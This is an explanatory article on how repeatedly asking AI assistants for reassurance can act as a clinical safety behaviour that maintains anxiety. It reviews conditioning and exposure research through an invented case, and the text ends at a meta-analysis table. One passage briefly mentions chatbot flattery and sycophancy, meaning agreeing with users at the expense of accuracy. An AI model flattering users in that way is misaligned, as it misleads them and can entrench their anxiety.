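# When an AI assistant's help becomes a safety behaviour that maintains the user's problem

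## What is a safety behaviour, and how can asking an AI for help become one?

In clinical psychology, a safety behaviour is something a person does to prevent or escape a feared outcome, and that may keep them from finding out whether the fear was justified. Examples include checking one's pulse, gripping a balcony rail and asking a partner for reassurance. Psychologists use the idea to explain why anxiety disorders persist. Some therapists and researchers now apply it to the use of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which can answer a worried question, approve a message or choose between two options at any hour, as often as the user likes.

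An invented case shows how this could happen. Ruth works in the accounts office of a building firm and has to tell a supplier that an invoice is £240 too high. Her four-sentence email looks curt to her, and she imagines the supplier reading it as an accusation and ringing her manager. So she pastes it into an AI assistant and asks whether it sounds rude. The assistant answers that it is polite and clear. She feels better at once and sends it, and the supplier replies that afternoon with a corrected invoice. Two days later she asks again about an email to someone else. By the end of the month she checks every email with the assistant before sending it, and on bad days she rephrases the question and asks again in case the first answer missed something.

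### The terms, applied to Ruth

Ruth holds a threat belief: she predicts that a plainly worded email will offend people and that she will suffer for it. She could respond with avoidance, which means staying away from a feared situation, task or feeling, or getting someone else to deal with it. Leaving the invoice unchallenged would count, and so would having the assistant write the whole email so that she never has to choose a word. Instead, she sends her own email, but only after having the assistant check it. The check is a safety behaviour because she relies on it for protection while doing what she fears. It is also reassurance seeking, because she asks for confirmation that a feared thing is not so, sometimes again after an adequate answer. A reassurance episode is one such request, driven by the urge to end uncertainty, together with the answer it receives. Her requests may stem from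 intolerance of uncertainty, a tendency to find not knowing distressing in itself, even when harm is unlikely.

The check resembles a compulsion, but that term is narrower. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have obsessions, which are unwanted and distressing thoughts, urges or images. A compulsion is an act or mental ritual they repeat to reduce the distress or prevent harm. Asking for reassurance can be a compulsion, so research on OCD is relevant here. Ruth has not been diagnosed with OCD, and checking her emails is not enough for a diagnosis.

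Psychologists would explain Ruth's return to the assistant by negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant, in this case anxiety. She could instead send the emails unchecked and see what happens. When a person repeatedly meets a feared cue and no harm follows, the learned fear response declines, a process called extinction. Exposure treatment tries to produce that kind of change by having patients face what they fear. In exposure and response prevention (ERP), the standard behavioural treatment for OCD, patients also refrain from compulsions and safety behaviours during exposure. For Ruth, the equivalent would be sending routine emails for a week without using the assistant.

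If Ruth asked her husband to read her emails and he did so every evening, clinicians would call his help accommodation, which means taking part in another person's rituals or avoidance. Scaffolding can look the same on any one evening, but it is temporary help that lets a person do a task, and the helper withdraws it as the person's ability or confidence grows. For example, a colleague might go over Ruth's first five emails and leave her to send the sixth alone.

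Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, extends the idea of accommodation from relatives to chatbots. Barkhuff read 100 posts about AI on a Reddit forum for OCD and classed 31 of them as describing compulsions that involved AI, in which posters sought reassurance, confessed, or handed over decisions. One poster, whose situation resembled Ruth's, grew anxious when writing to a supervisor and used ChatGPT to phrase the emails. Another asked ChatGPT to help with decisions, including what to study, and thought they would otherwise keep asking their parents. Barkhuff coded the posts alone and did not select them at random, so we can't use them to estimate how common the pattern is. The posts do show that some people with OCD recognise it in themselves, often by its clinical name.

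### Salkovskis's claim, and a narrower definition

The psychologist Paul Salkovskis gave the classic account of safety behaviours in *The Importance of Behaviour in the Maintenance of Anxiety and Panic* (1991), which set out to explain why anxious people stay afraid even when what they fear repeatedly fails to happen. Someone may have fifty panic attacks without fainting and still fear that the next one will make them faint. Salkovskis argued that such people act on their beliefs. The person who fears fainting sits down, and the person who fears a heart attack stops exercising. Each feels immediate relief and can credit the precaution for the fact that nothing happened, so the belief survives an event that should have counted against it. In a passage reproduced in Psychology Tools' *Safety-Seeking Behaviors / Safety Behaviors*, Salkovskis added that the person may even see the episode as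 a "near miss", and so as further proof of danger.

Ruth's case fits this account. The supplier's friendly reply is evidence that her plain style offends nobody, but she can credit the assistant's check instead. If the assistant had suggested softening one phrase, she might have concluded that she had narrowly avoided giving offence. The case was built to match the account, so it is only an illustration. Salkovskis was also writing about graver fears than Ruth's, such as death and illness, although he included humiliation.

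Salkovskis defined safety behaviours as "overt or covert avoidance of feared outcomes" within a specific situation. Covert avoidance includes mental acts such as silently rehearsing a sentence before speaking. Telch and Lancaster (2012), in *Is There Room for Safety Behaviors in Exposure Therapy for Anxiety Disorders?*, found this definition too broad because it doesn't distinguish wearing a seat belt, which guards against a real danger, from repeatedly checking one's pulse when anxious. It also omits a feature they considered central in anxious patients, that the threat is mistaken or exaggerated. They proposed counting only "unnecessary" actions that a person takes to prevent, escape or lessen a perceived threat.

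They also rejected a rival definition, from a review by Helbig-Lang and Petermann, that treats safety behaviours as faulty ways of regulating emotion. They pointed out that many patients are guarding against something other than anxiety. A person with claustrophobia, for example, avoids the lift for fear of being trapped. Ruth seems to want both to keep the supplier from taking offence and to stop feeling sick about it. An assistant's answer can serve either wish, and the wording of her question doesn't show which one led her to ask.

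The narrower definition is more useful for AI assistants because it doesn't treat every request for proofreading as a symptom. However, it requires someone to judge whether the precaution was necessary, which is hard when the danger is partly real, as it often is. *Safety behaviours or safety precautions* raises this difficulty for people with chronic health problems, who have good reason to monitor their bodies but can still do it in a way that feeds their anxiety. Email presents a milder version of the problem. Some emails do give offence, and it is prudent to get a second opinion on a letter to a bereaved customer. Asking for the same check on a routine invoice query for the fortieth time is harder to justify.

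### Why function decides

Clinicians deal with this ambiguity by asking about a behaviour's function, meaning what it does for the person. *What are Safety Behaviours*, an information sheet from the Centre for Clinical Interventions, a Western Australian health service, gives the example of wearing headphones on a bus. One passenger wears them to enjoy music and another because talking to strangers is frightening. Only the anxious passenger is using them as a safety behaviour.

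Requests to an assistant divide in the same way. Suppose that Ruth's colleague Tomasz, who learned English as an adult, pastes in a similar email and asks the same question. He learns that "you must" sounds harsher than he intended, changes it to "could you", and uses the softer form unprompted the following week. His request helped him finish the task and left him better able to do the next one, whereas Ruth's relieved a doubt that returned two days later. The sheet suggests that people who are unsure about a behaviour ask themselves how anxious they would feel if they could not do it. If the assistant were offline, Tomasz would be mildly annoyed but would send his email anyway, while Ruth would leave hers unsent.

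The function of asking for help can also change while its form stays the same. One poster in Barkhuff's sample began by asking a chatbot for help with homework, moved on to questions about what to wear and what to eat, and ended up using it every day. There was no obvious moment when a new behaviour began. A user may start with entirely practical requests and still learn from them that the chatbot is a source of relief.

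### Three claims to test

The suspicion about AI assistants comes down to three claims, and each could be false while the others hold.

1. The help relieves. Ruth's anxiety falls when the answer arrives.
2. The relief brings repetition. She asks again because asking calmed her, and would ask less often if it had not.
3. The repetition prevents learning. After a month of checks she still believes that an unchecked email would offend, whereas a month of unchecked emails would have weakened the belief.

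In the Academy of CBT's *Assessing AI Use in CBT*, an exposure therapist describes repeatedly asking ChatGPT about a new baby's sleep and health, and reports the same habit in clients with OCD, generalised anxiety and social anxiety. In this account, an intrusive thought raises the client's anxiety, asking the AI lowers it, and over time the client trusts their own judgement less. This is a practitioner's observation, without measurements or a comparison group, so it justifies investigation but is weak evidence for any conclusion.

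Relief is the easiest of the three to observe, because researchers can ask people how they feel before and after an answer. Repetition is easy to count but harder to explain, since Ruth might return because the check is free, takes ten seconds and improves her emails. The argument that checking is harmful depends mainly on the claim about learning. If checking does nothing to preserve her fear, it is a slightly fussy habit rather than a clinical problem. To test that claim, researchers would have to compare people who get reassurance from an assistant with similar people who do not, and see what both groups believe and do when the assistant is absent. No study found so far has done this. The argument therefore relies on an analogy with other safety behaviours, and researchers disagree about whether even those are always harmful.

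The problem also differs from sycophancy, loss of skill and emotional attachment, which are other concerns people raise about AI assistants. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. But Ruth's assistant was right about her email, and in a case of reassurance seeking that the medical publisher JMIR put up for discussion, the AI's answers were measured and medically reasonable. Loss of skill means that a person can no longer do a task unaided, but Ruth can write good emails and doesn't believe that they are good. Emotional attachment is a bond with the chatbot itself. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, found users of the companion app CharacterAI describing symptoms of withdrawal during outages. Ruth, however, would be content with any tool that answered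 her question.

### How many people ask AI for this kind of help

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many people could fall into the pattern, because they ask about emotional support or advice in general. The best recent figure for US adults comes from Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), a February 2026 survey in which 10% said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Twice as many, 20%, used them for medical advice, which is also likely to include anxious questions. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, the share seeking emotional support or advice fell from 20% of those aged 18 to 29 to 2% of those aged 65 and over.

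In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 people in the US aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025 and found that 13.1% had used generative AI for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous. The share was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21, though only 147 respondents were in that group. Most of the same team surveyed another 1,009 young people in November 2025, and *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) put the overall share at 19.2%.

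Some of this apparent rapid growth is probably real, but the wording of the question had changed slightly, and the newcomers seem to be mostly occasional users. The share of users who sought such advice at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%, so these frequent users were about one in twelve of all young people in both surveys. Frequent use matters here because the theory is about repetition. In the later survey, 5.8% of users, or roughly one in a hundred of all respondents, asked daily or almost daily.

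About nine in ten users in both surveys called the advice somewhat or very helpful. McBain and colleagues warn that such ratings may reflect the chatbot's flattery rather than the quality of its advice. The ratings also don't rule out a safety behaviour, which people repeat because it feels helpful. A husband who reads the same kind of email every evening will eventually notice the repetition, but 63.3% of the young users in the later survey had told nobody that they were asking a chatbot.

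British figures are higher. The AI Security Institute found that 33% of 2,028 UK participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily, but it counted companionship and social interaction as well as support. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports 31% among regular users of language models surveyed in December 2025, including people who ask for help with decisions. Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turn to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health, as do almost half of users in severe psychological distress.

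Surveys disagree in large part because they count different people and ask different questions. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which estimates ran from 3% to 70% of AI users, and the reviewers themselves put the figure at roughly 27%. None of the published figures separates people who wanted information from people who wanted a doubt to stop, or shows how often anyone came back with the same question. The surveys would also miss Ruth, who would probably say she used the assistant for "tasks at work", as 38% of employed adults did in the Pew survey.

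## How can relief today keep the fear alive?

Ruth feels better each time the assistant approves an email, yet after a month she is more cautious than when she began. Psychologists have four main explanations for how this can happen. They concern the reward that relief provides, the way people explain their own safety, what people can learn while a precaution is in place, and how new learning competes with an old fear. Ruth's case fits all four. But researchers developed them mainly by studying physical acts, such as pressing a button or sitting down, and the explanations lead to different predictions when the precaution is a sentence.

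### Relief as a reward

The oldest explanation is negative reinforcement. Treanor and Barry, in *Treatment of Avoidance Behavior as an Adjunct to Exposure Therapy*, trace it to the psychologist Mowrer, who proposed in 1951 that people keep avoiding things because avoidance lowers their anxiety. Ruth feels that relief before the supplier has opened the email, so nothing the supplier does can affect it.

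This explains why Ruth asks again, but not why she is still afraid. She could in principle enjoy the relief and also notice that her suppliers never take offence. The other accounts are attempts to explain why the suppliers' friendly replies don't reduce her fear.

Some researchers doubt that relief drives the behaviour at all. Wong and Pittig (2021), in *A dimensional measure of safety behavior*, describe a rival model from the psychologist Peter Lovibond, in which people take a precaution because they expect harm without it, and feel less afraid afterwards because they no longer expect harm. The two views predict different behaviour if the assistant's answers stop calming Ruth. If she asks for relief, she should slowly lose the habit, but if she asks because she expects trouble otherwise, she should go on for as long as she thinks unchecked emails are dangerous. Zaboski, Sugino and King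 (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, report that people with OCD escalate their requests when an answer feels insufficiently certain. That seems to fit the expectation model better, although occasional relief could also keep the habit going.

### Crediting the precaution

Salkovskis proposed that people stay afraid because they wrongly credit their safety to their precautions, thinking "I was safe because I checked." If so, people who drop their precautions should lose more of their fear than people who spend the same time in the same situation but keep taking precautions.

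Salkovskis and his co-workers tested this in 1999 with patients who had panic disorder and agoraphobia, a fear of places where escape or help would be difficult. The patients took a behaviour test and then spent about 15 minutes in a situation they feared. Some stopped their usual precautions during that time, while others kept them up. When the patients repeated the test within two days, catastrophic beliefs and anxiety had fallen significantly more in those who had stopped. Questionnaires on clinical anxiety showed the same difference.

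This is good evidence that precautions can reduce the benefit of facing a fear, because both groups had the same amount of exposure. It is weaker evidence for misattribution in particular, because patients who have just managed without their precautions may also feel more capable in general, and two days is a short follow-up. A later pilot trial, Salkovskis, Hackmann and colleagues' *Belief disconfirmation versus habituation approaches to situational exposure in panic disorder*, compared exposure designed to disprove the feared catastrophe with exposure designed to let anxiety wear off. Craske, Treanor and colleagues (2014) cite it in *Maximizing exposure therapy* as support for disproof, but call it "one small study".

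Telch and Lancaster list several alternatives to the misattribution explanation. Managing a precaution may use up the attention a person needs to notice that nothing bad is happening. Relying on it may weaken their confidence that they could cope without it. Some protective acts, such as looking for the exits, may themselves signal danger and keep the body's fear response active.

The simplest form of misattribution, in which people credit a safety aid with saving them, can't easily explain one experiment from Telch's laboratory. People with claustrophobia went through six exposure trials in a small chamber. One group had safety aids and had to use at least one on every trial, a second had the same aids but was asked to try not to use them, and a third had none. Without the aids, 94% of participants improved significantly, against 44% with them, and using the aids was no more harmful than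 having them available. Someone who never uses an aid can hardly credit it with saving them, although they might think "I could always have used it". The result is uncertain because a 2011 replication failed to reproduce it.

The wider evidence is also mixed. In *The effects of safety behaviors during exposure therapy for anxiety*, Blakey and Abramowitz (2016) concluded that safety behaviours tend to interfere with exposure, but noted that a meta-analysis had found the pooled data inconclusive.

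### Protection from extinction

Researchers can study the same question in the laboratory without asking people why they think they stayed safe. Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, first taught participants that some neutral stimuli predicted an electric shock, and then that pressing a button would prevent it. Next they presented one of the feared stimuli without shocks to an experimental group and a control group. Only the experimental group could still press the button during this phase. Finally, they presented the stimulus to both groups without the button.

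The control group showed ordinary extinction. Their expectation of shock had fallen, and so had their skin conductance, a measure of arousal based on sweating. The experimental group still expected a shock and still sweated, because pressing the button had protected their fear from extinction. Wong and Pittig cite four further experiments with the same pattern.

A safety signal can have this effect without any action by the participant. *Protection from extinction in human fear conditioning* (Lovibond, Davis and O'Flaherty, 2000) describes two earlier experiments in which the feared stimulus was presented together with a second stimulus that predicted no shock. When the feared stimulus later appeared alone, the fear came back. Ruth's case is closer to this, since an assistant's "that sounds fine" does nothing to the supplier and only signals that no harm is coming.

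Treanor and Barry explain the effect with a learning rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972:

change in V = rate × (outcome − sum of V)

V is how strongly a cue predicts harm. It is positive for a fear cue and negative for a safety signal. The outcome is 0 if no harm follows. The sum adds up V for every cue present, and the rate sets how fast people learn. The difference in brackets is the surprise, so people learn nothing when they get exactly what they expected.

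Suppose a plainly worded email has a V of 0.8 for Ruth and the rate is 0.3. She sends one without checking it and nothing bad happens. The change is 0.3 × (0 − 0.8), or −0.24, so her fear falls to 0.56. A second uneventful email takes it to 0.39 and a third to 0.27.

Now suppose she checks with the assistant first and trusts it completely, so its approval has a value of −0.8. The two values sum to 0, which matches the outcome, so there is no surprise and her fear stays at 0.8 however many emails she sends.

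If she trusts the assistant only half as much, its approval has a value of −0.4 and the sum is 0.4. Both cues then change by 0.3 × (0 − 0.4), or −0.12, so her fear falls to 0.68 and the approval falls to −0.52. Both keep falling until they cancel out, with fear at 0.6 and approval at −0.6.

| Uneventful emails sent | Fear, no check | Fear, check worth −0.8 | Fear, check starting at −0.4 | Value of that weaker check |
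|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.68 | −0.52 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.57 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.61 | −0.59 |
| Very many | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.60 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a half-trusted check can allow some learning and then stop it for good. The check also gains strength, from −0.4 to −0.6, although it has prevented nothing. Ruth therefore comes to rely on the assistant more because of emails that would have gone perfectly well without it. When it is offline, nothing offsets the fear value that remains.

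Two experiments in *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* (van Uijen and colleagues, 2018) fit this picture fairly well. A safety behaviour that made the threat impossible prevented extinction, while one that only made the threat less severe prevented it in only some participants.

### What the rule leaves out

Some of the rule's predictions are wrong. Treanor and Barry point out that it predicts a safety signal should lose its value when it appears by itself. If the signal's value is −0.5 and no harm follows, the surprise is positive, so the value should rise towards 0. Many animal studies have failed to find this. The exceptions are experiments in which the outcome could go in both directions. In one of them, participants learned how foods affected a fictional person's hormone levels, and the safety signal lost its value only if they knew that the levels could fall as well as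 rise. Treanor and Barry suggest that social fears may be like this, because other people's responses range from rejection through indifference to approval, whereas a heart attack either happens or does not.

The rule also fails when two fear cues appear together. If each has a value of 0.8, their sum is 1.6, and the rule predicts that each will lose 0.48 at the first uneventful meeting, twice as much as it would lose alone. But Lovibond, Davis and O'Flaherty found that adding a second fear cue disrupted extinction of the first. They suggested that people may learn that a particular combination is safe and apply little of that learning to the individual cues.

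The rule's most serious omission is the return of fear. Under the rule, three unchecked emails lower Ruth's fear from 0.8 to 0.27, and it can rise again only if something bad happens after an email. In reality, extinguished fears often return, sometimes without any new harm.

### A new memory that competes with the old one

Inhibitory learning theory starts from that fact. Craske and colleagues argue that extinction leaves the original fear memory intact and adds a second one, that the feared cue no longer predicts harm. What the person feels later depends on which of the two memories wins. They list four ways in which the old one can come back:

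- **Spontaneous recovery:** fear returns as time passes. A person who has overcome a fear of flying and then doesn't fly for years may find it waiting.
- **Renewal:** fear returns in a new setting, for example when someone who practised with a therapist meets the feared thing alone.
- **Reinstatement:** fear returns after some other bad event. A rejection in one social situation may revive a fear of asking questions at work.
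- **Rapid reacquisition:** if the feared harm does happen again, the person relearns the fear faster than they first learned it.

So Ruth could send unchecked emails happily for a month and still relapse after a long holiday, a change of job or a complaint about something unrelated. On this theory, treatment aims to make the new memory strong and easy to retrieve. The main tool is expectancy violation, the gap between the harm a person predicted and what happened. To make the gap as large as possible, Craske and colleagues ask patients for a specific prediction that can turn out to be false, such as "They will reject me" or "The supplier will ring my manager". "I will get anxious" is no use, because it may well come true.

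The theory also changes how to interpret relief. Craske and colleagues cite several studies, in animals and people, in which the fear left at the end of an exposure session did not predict fear at follow-up. This challenges an older view that fear must subside during exposure for the treatment to work. They also cite an experiment in which patients who feared bodily sensations did better if they continued the exposure until they rated the chance of harm below 5%. If this is right, Ruth's calm after an answer is not evidence that she will be less afraid next week.

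Restoring a precaution can revive a fear that faded while it was unavailable. Vervliet and Indekeu, in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, trained people to prevent a shock by pressing a button, then extinguished the fear while the button was unavailable. According to Treanor and Barry's summary, reported fear and physiological arousal both fell, but the fear returned when the button was available again. One explanation is renewal, in which an extinguished fear returns when the setting changes, with the button as part of the setting. For Ruth, this would mean that a month without the assistant might not stop her fear from returning once she could use it again.

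Vervliet and Indekeu chose a button because participants lose nothing by pressing it, and argued that such precautions may be especially persistent. Wong and Pittig found that when participants had to give up a reward to avoid a shock, they avoided less, and this helped extinction to begin. Asking an assistant that answers in ten seconds is closer to pressing the button than to giving up a reward.

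### Can a precaution create fear?

Several studies have tested whether precautions can increase a fear as well as preserve it. In *The effects of safety behaviors on the fear of contamination*, Deacon and Maack (2008) recruited 30 students with a low fear of contamination and 26 with a high one. After a baseline week, the students spent a week carrying hand sanitiser, disinfecting surfaces at home and washing after touching anything that might be dirty. Afterwards, both groups rated contaminated objects as more threatening and avoided them more. However, the study had no comparison group that carried on as normal, so Telch and Lancaster treat the findings as correlational.

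Olatunji, Etzel and colleagues (2011) made the comparison in *The effects of safety behaviors on health anxiety*. In a thesis with the same title and design, 30 students took health precautions daily for a week, such as taking their temperature and checking their pulse, while another 30 only monitored their normal habits. Health anxiety, fear of contamination and avoidance rose in the first group. General anxiety did not differ between the groups, which makes it less likely that the task was simply stressful. The analysis suggested that the precautions had these effects by making students think about their health more often. This mechanism is simpler than misattribution, and it could apply to anyone who asks an AI assistant forty times a month whether they sound rude.

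People may also treat their own caution as evidence of danger. Gangemi and colleagues (2012) describe this inference in the subtitle of *Behavior as information*, "If I avoid, then there must be a danger". In their study, patients with anxiety disorders rated objectively safe scenarios as more dangerous when the person in them used a safety behaviour.

The most controlled test comes from van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues (2022), in *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs*. Participants saw three coloured squares, only one of which ever led to a shock, and learned to cancel the shock by pressing a button. The researchers then gave the experimental group the button for a square that had always been safe. After the button was taken away, that group still expected a shock from the safe square as much as before, whereas the control group's expectation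 had fallen.

The team then pooled this experiment with two earlier ones, giving 213 students in total. Expectation of shock from the safe square had risen meaningfully in 26% of those who had used the button (26 of 99), against 3% of the controls (3 of 114). Most people's expectations did not change in either group. The pooled result held up when the researchers varied the rules for excluding participants. But in the new experiment alone, the difference in how expectations changed over time disappeared when they put back the 32 of 100 recruits they had excluded, many for not using the button as required. There was also no effect on skin conductance. A needless precaution seems to make a minority of people more fearful, at least in what they say they expect.

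### How checking can feed doubt

For people who check, the fear often involves uncertainty about something they have already done, such as turning off the gas. In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*, van den Hout and Kindt (2003) tested whether checking itself could produce that uncertainty. Healthy volunteers used a computer mouse to turn three of six virtual gas rings on and off and then check them. They then reported which rings they had just checked and how much they trusted their memory. Half of them repeated this for about twenty rounds with the gas rings, while the other half did the same with virtual light bulbs. Finally, everyone did the gas rings once more.

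Those who had kept checking the rings remembered them about as accurately as before, but their memories had become less vivid and detailed, and they trusted those memories less. The light-bulb group showed no such change. Two experiments, with 39 and 40 participants, produced this result. So did a third, with two groups of 20, which left out the first memory test in case it had put people on their guard. Van den Hout and Kindt argue that repetition makes the task familiar, so people stop taking in what they see and then distrust the vague memory that results.

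This finding has held up better than most in the field. In *Repeated checking really does cause memory distrust* (2006), Radomsky, Gilchrist and Dussault had 50 students check either a stove or a tap in a real kitchen, and again confidence fell only in those who had checked the stove. *OCD-like checking in the lab* (van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues, 2017) pooled 28 studies with 1,622 participants, only 93 of whom had OCD. Checking reduced confidence by 0.89 standard deviations, a large effect. Accuracy also fell, by 0.34, so some of the doubt was justified.

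In *The Paradoxical Effect of Repeated Body Checking on Subjective Uncertainty* (Ben Zaken Linn, Kalanthroff and Weinbach, 2024), 77 women spent seven and a half minutes examining parts of either their own bodies or a toy truck. Only the women who had been checking their bodies became less certain about which body part they had last checked, although nearly all the women remembered correctly.

The stove effect has limits. The replication catalogue FORRT, in its entry for *Further Evidence That Repeated Checking Leads to Reduced Memory Confidence*, lists a 2020 study by Burns and colleagues that reproduced the effect but was titled *Not all checking decreases memory confidence*. The review *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* reports that researchers have replicated the effect even with mental checks, in which people only imagine going over the knobs. It also describes an experiment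 in which people whose confidence in their memory had been lowered felt more doubt and a stronger urge to check. Together, these findings form a loop in which checking lowers confidence and low confidence prompts more checking.

### When the precaution is a sentence

Sitting down might prevent a faint, and pressing the button did prevent a shock. But telling Ruth "your email is polite" changes nothing outside her head, because the supplier receives the same email either way. Each account treats this distinction differently.

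Through negative reinforcement, any answer that calms a user makes her more likely to ask again. A warm, definite answer should therefore build the habit of asking faster than a hedged one that leaves her uneasy.

Misattribution should be weaker for pure reassurance than for a physical act. If the assistant changed nothing, Ruth has little to credit it with, and she might reasonably conclude that her email was polite all along. But she may still credit its judgement, deciding that approved emails are safe and learning nothing about unapproved ones, since she never sends any. If the assistant rewrites a phrase, she can credit the change, and the case becomes much more like sitting down to prevent a faint.

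In the protection account, the more convincingly the sentence lowers her expectation of harm when she presses send, the less she learns from the supplier's friendly reply. However, a good explanation might also persuade her that plain emails are normal in her trade. She would then fear the email itself less, and she could use that information without the assistant. The same words could therefore act as a safety signal for one person and as a correction for another, and the difference would show in whether they needed to ask next time.

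Inhibitory learning theory's most distinctive prediction is about timing. Craske and colleagues warn that telling patients "I am unlikely to be bitten by the dog" before or during exposure may weaken learning, because it shrinks the gap between what patients expect and what happens. They now save such discussion for afterwards, when it can help the new memory to last. The theory therefore predicts that Ruth will learn less if the assistant tells her before she sends the email that nobody will mind, and more if, after the reply, it helps her compare what she predicted with what happened. Physical precautions, by contrast, have no useful equivalent after the event. Craske and colleagues deduce their warning from the theory, though, and say only that such reassurance "may" weaken learning.

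The same problem may arise in treatment itself. *Making Sense of Non-Response* reports interviews with people who had received concentrated exposure therapy for OCD. One participant recalled how good it felt to hear a therapist say "You are allowed to do this now". Another had not felt afraid at all because the therapist provided safety. The researchers suggest that the therapist may have served as a safety cue for some participants, which could have made it harder for them to tolerate distress alone later. These few recollections cannot show that the reassurance caused a poor result, but they do show that spoken permission can take the fear out of an exercise designed to provoke it.

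The checking experiments are the hardest to apply to Ruth because they measured memory for an action, and she can scroll up and reread the answer whenever she likes. If repeated asking weakens anything, it is more likely to be her confidence in her own judgement of tone, which none of these experiments measured.

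## When do safety behaviours do no harm, or even help?

*Safety behaviour: A reconsideration* (Rachman, Radomsky and Shafran, 2008) argues for the "judicious use" of safety behaviours, meaning use "in a limited manner and only for a limited period", mainly early in treatment or when a patient gets stuck. It challenges the advice cognitive therapists often give patients starting exposure treatment, which is to stop these behaviours at once. For Ruth, that would mean no longer checking her emails, which would be best if precautions always preserved fear.

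### The case for judicious use

Their main reason was that, although exposure works well on average, some people refuse it and others drop out. Someone allowed to wear gloves when approaching a snake might accept a treatment they would otherwise turn down, and stay long enough to learn from it. Telch and Lancaster list other benefits that Rachman's team expected, including a greater sense of control and longer exposure. Safety behaviours might also help patients practise in new places. Blakey and Abramowitz give the example of a man with contamination fears who will touch the door handles in his own building without washing afterwards, but won't touch the ones in a shopping mall. If his therapist lets him wash after touching the mall's handles, he may agree to touch those too.

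Earlier experiments gave the idea some support. Bandura, Jeffery and Wright found in 1974 that people with a fear of snakes made more progress with a moderate or large number of protective aids than with few. Rachman later suggested placing the source of safety at the end of a journey, so that people with agoraphobia would have to travel through places they feared to reach it. In a 1989 trial with 19 patients, travelling towards safety worked better than travelling with a therapist.

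The evidence that aids make exposure more acceptable is mixed. In two studies, of 469 and 526 people, participants who read descriptions of exposure therapy preferred versions that allowed safety behaviours early on. In a third, volunteers who wore rubber gloves to touch contaminated objects found the exercise more acceptable than those with bare hands did, and completed more steps. But four other experiments, in which people went through exposure with or without aids, found no difference in acceptability. None of these studies recruited people who were seeking treatment, so they can't show whether aids stop patients from refusing exposure or dropping out.

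Aids seem to help people get started. Milosevic and Radomsky (2008) gave some snake-fearful students protective gear for a 45-minute session. These students got closer to the snake in the first 15 minutes, but the others had caught up by the end. Hood and colleagues (2010) saw the same pattern with spiders, but a week later the students who had used aids stayed further away from the spider again, while the others had kept their gains.

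That result illustrates the main objection, which is that an aid may bring people closer to what they fear but weaken what they learn there. Blakey and Abramowitz add that exposure shouldn't guarantee a good outcome. Dogs sometimes bite and strangers sometimes laugh, and a patient who finds this bearable learns something a fully protected patient cannot. They advise therapists to eliminate safety behaviours as soon as patients are willing. Rachman's team were cautious too, warning against introducing aids into treatment prematurely. Lancaster (2017) points out in *A Multi-Method Investigation of the Acquisition and Treatment of Pathological Fear* that both sides want precautions reduced over the course of treatment. They disagree about whether adding one can ever improve the result.

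### What the trials found

The best-known trial in favour of allowing safety behaviours is by Rachman, Shafran and colleagues (2011). Eighty participants repeatedly touched something they found contaminating, 20 times at one visit and 16 at the next. Half used a hygienic wipe after each touch. Fear, disgust and the sense of danger fell about equally in both groups, and those with wipes felt less contaminated. Two experiments by van den Hout and colleagues also found that cleaning did not hinder improvement. But Blakey and Abramowitz note that the wipes in Rachman's trial were also associated with a return of fear at follow-up. Lancaster classed the trial's main comparison as unequal because one group still had its safety behaviour when the researchers measured the outcome.

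Bowie's doctoral trial, *The use of safety behaviours during in vivo exposure for anxiety* (2015), found the opposite. It assigned 33 people with a sub-clinical fear of spiders to exposure without safety behaviours, exposure with them, or no exposure. People did better after exposure without safety behaviours than after exposure with them, both straight afterwards and at follow-up. Each group had only 11 people, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

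Telch and Lancaster counted 11 trials that compared exposure therapy with and without safety aids available. Aids reduced the benefit in four and made no difference to fear in seven. Two of those seven had fewer than ten people per group, so they could easily have missed a real effect, and another took the aids away before the end.

Reviewers have also disagreed. In *Tolerate or eliminate?* (2010), Helbig-Lang and Petermann generally cautioned against safety behaviours, but warned that the evidence depends on whether participants follow their instructions, which many did not do in at least one trial. Meulders and colleagues' *The use of safety-seeking behavior in exposure-based treatments for fear and anxiety* (2016), the inconclusive meta-analysis that Blakey and Abramowitz cited, found no significant effect of adding safety behaviours and a borderline benefit from removing them. Results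 varied widely between studies.

Lancaster repeated the analysis with stricter rules in a dissertation that Telch supervised. The new analysis left out studies in which the same people tried both conditions, since the first can affect the second. It also separated tests in which both groups had the same access to aids from tests in which only one group had them. The table gives the results as Hedges' g, the difference between groups in standard deviations. A positive figure means people with fewer safety behaviours did better.

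| Comparison | Number of comparisons | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding aids, groups tested on equal terms | 30 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| – specific phobias | 20 | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.23 |
| – other problems | 10 | −0.16 | −0.35 to 0.04 |
| – participants had to use the aids | 25 | 0.00 | −0.11 to 0.11 |
| – participants could choose whether to use them | 5 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.38 |
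| Adding aids, groups tested on unequal terms | 12 | −0.15 | −0.32 to 0.02 |
| Removing safety behaviours | 5 | 0.44 | 0.21 to 0.67 |

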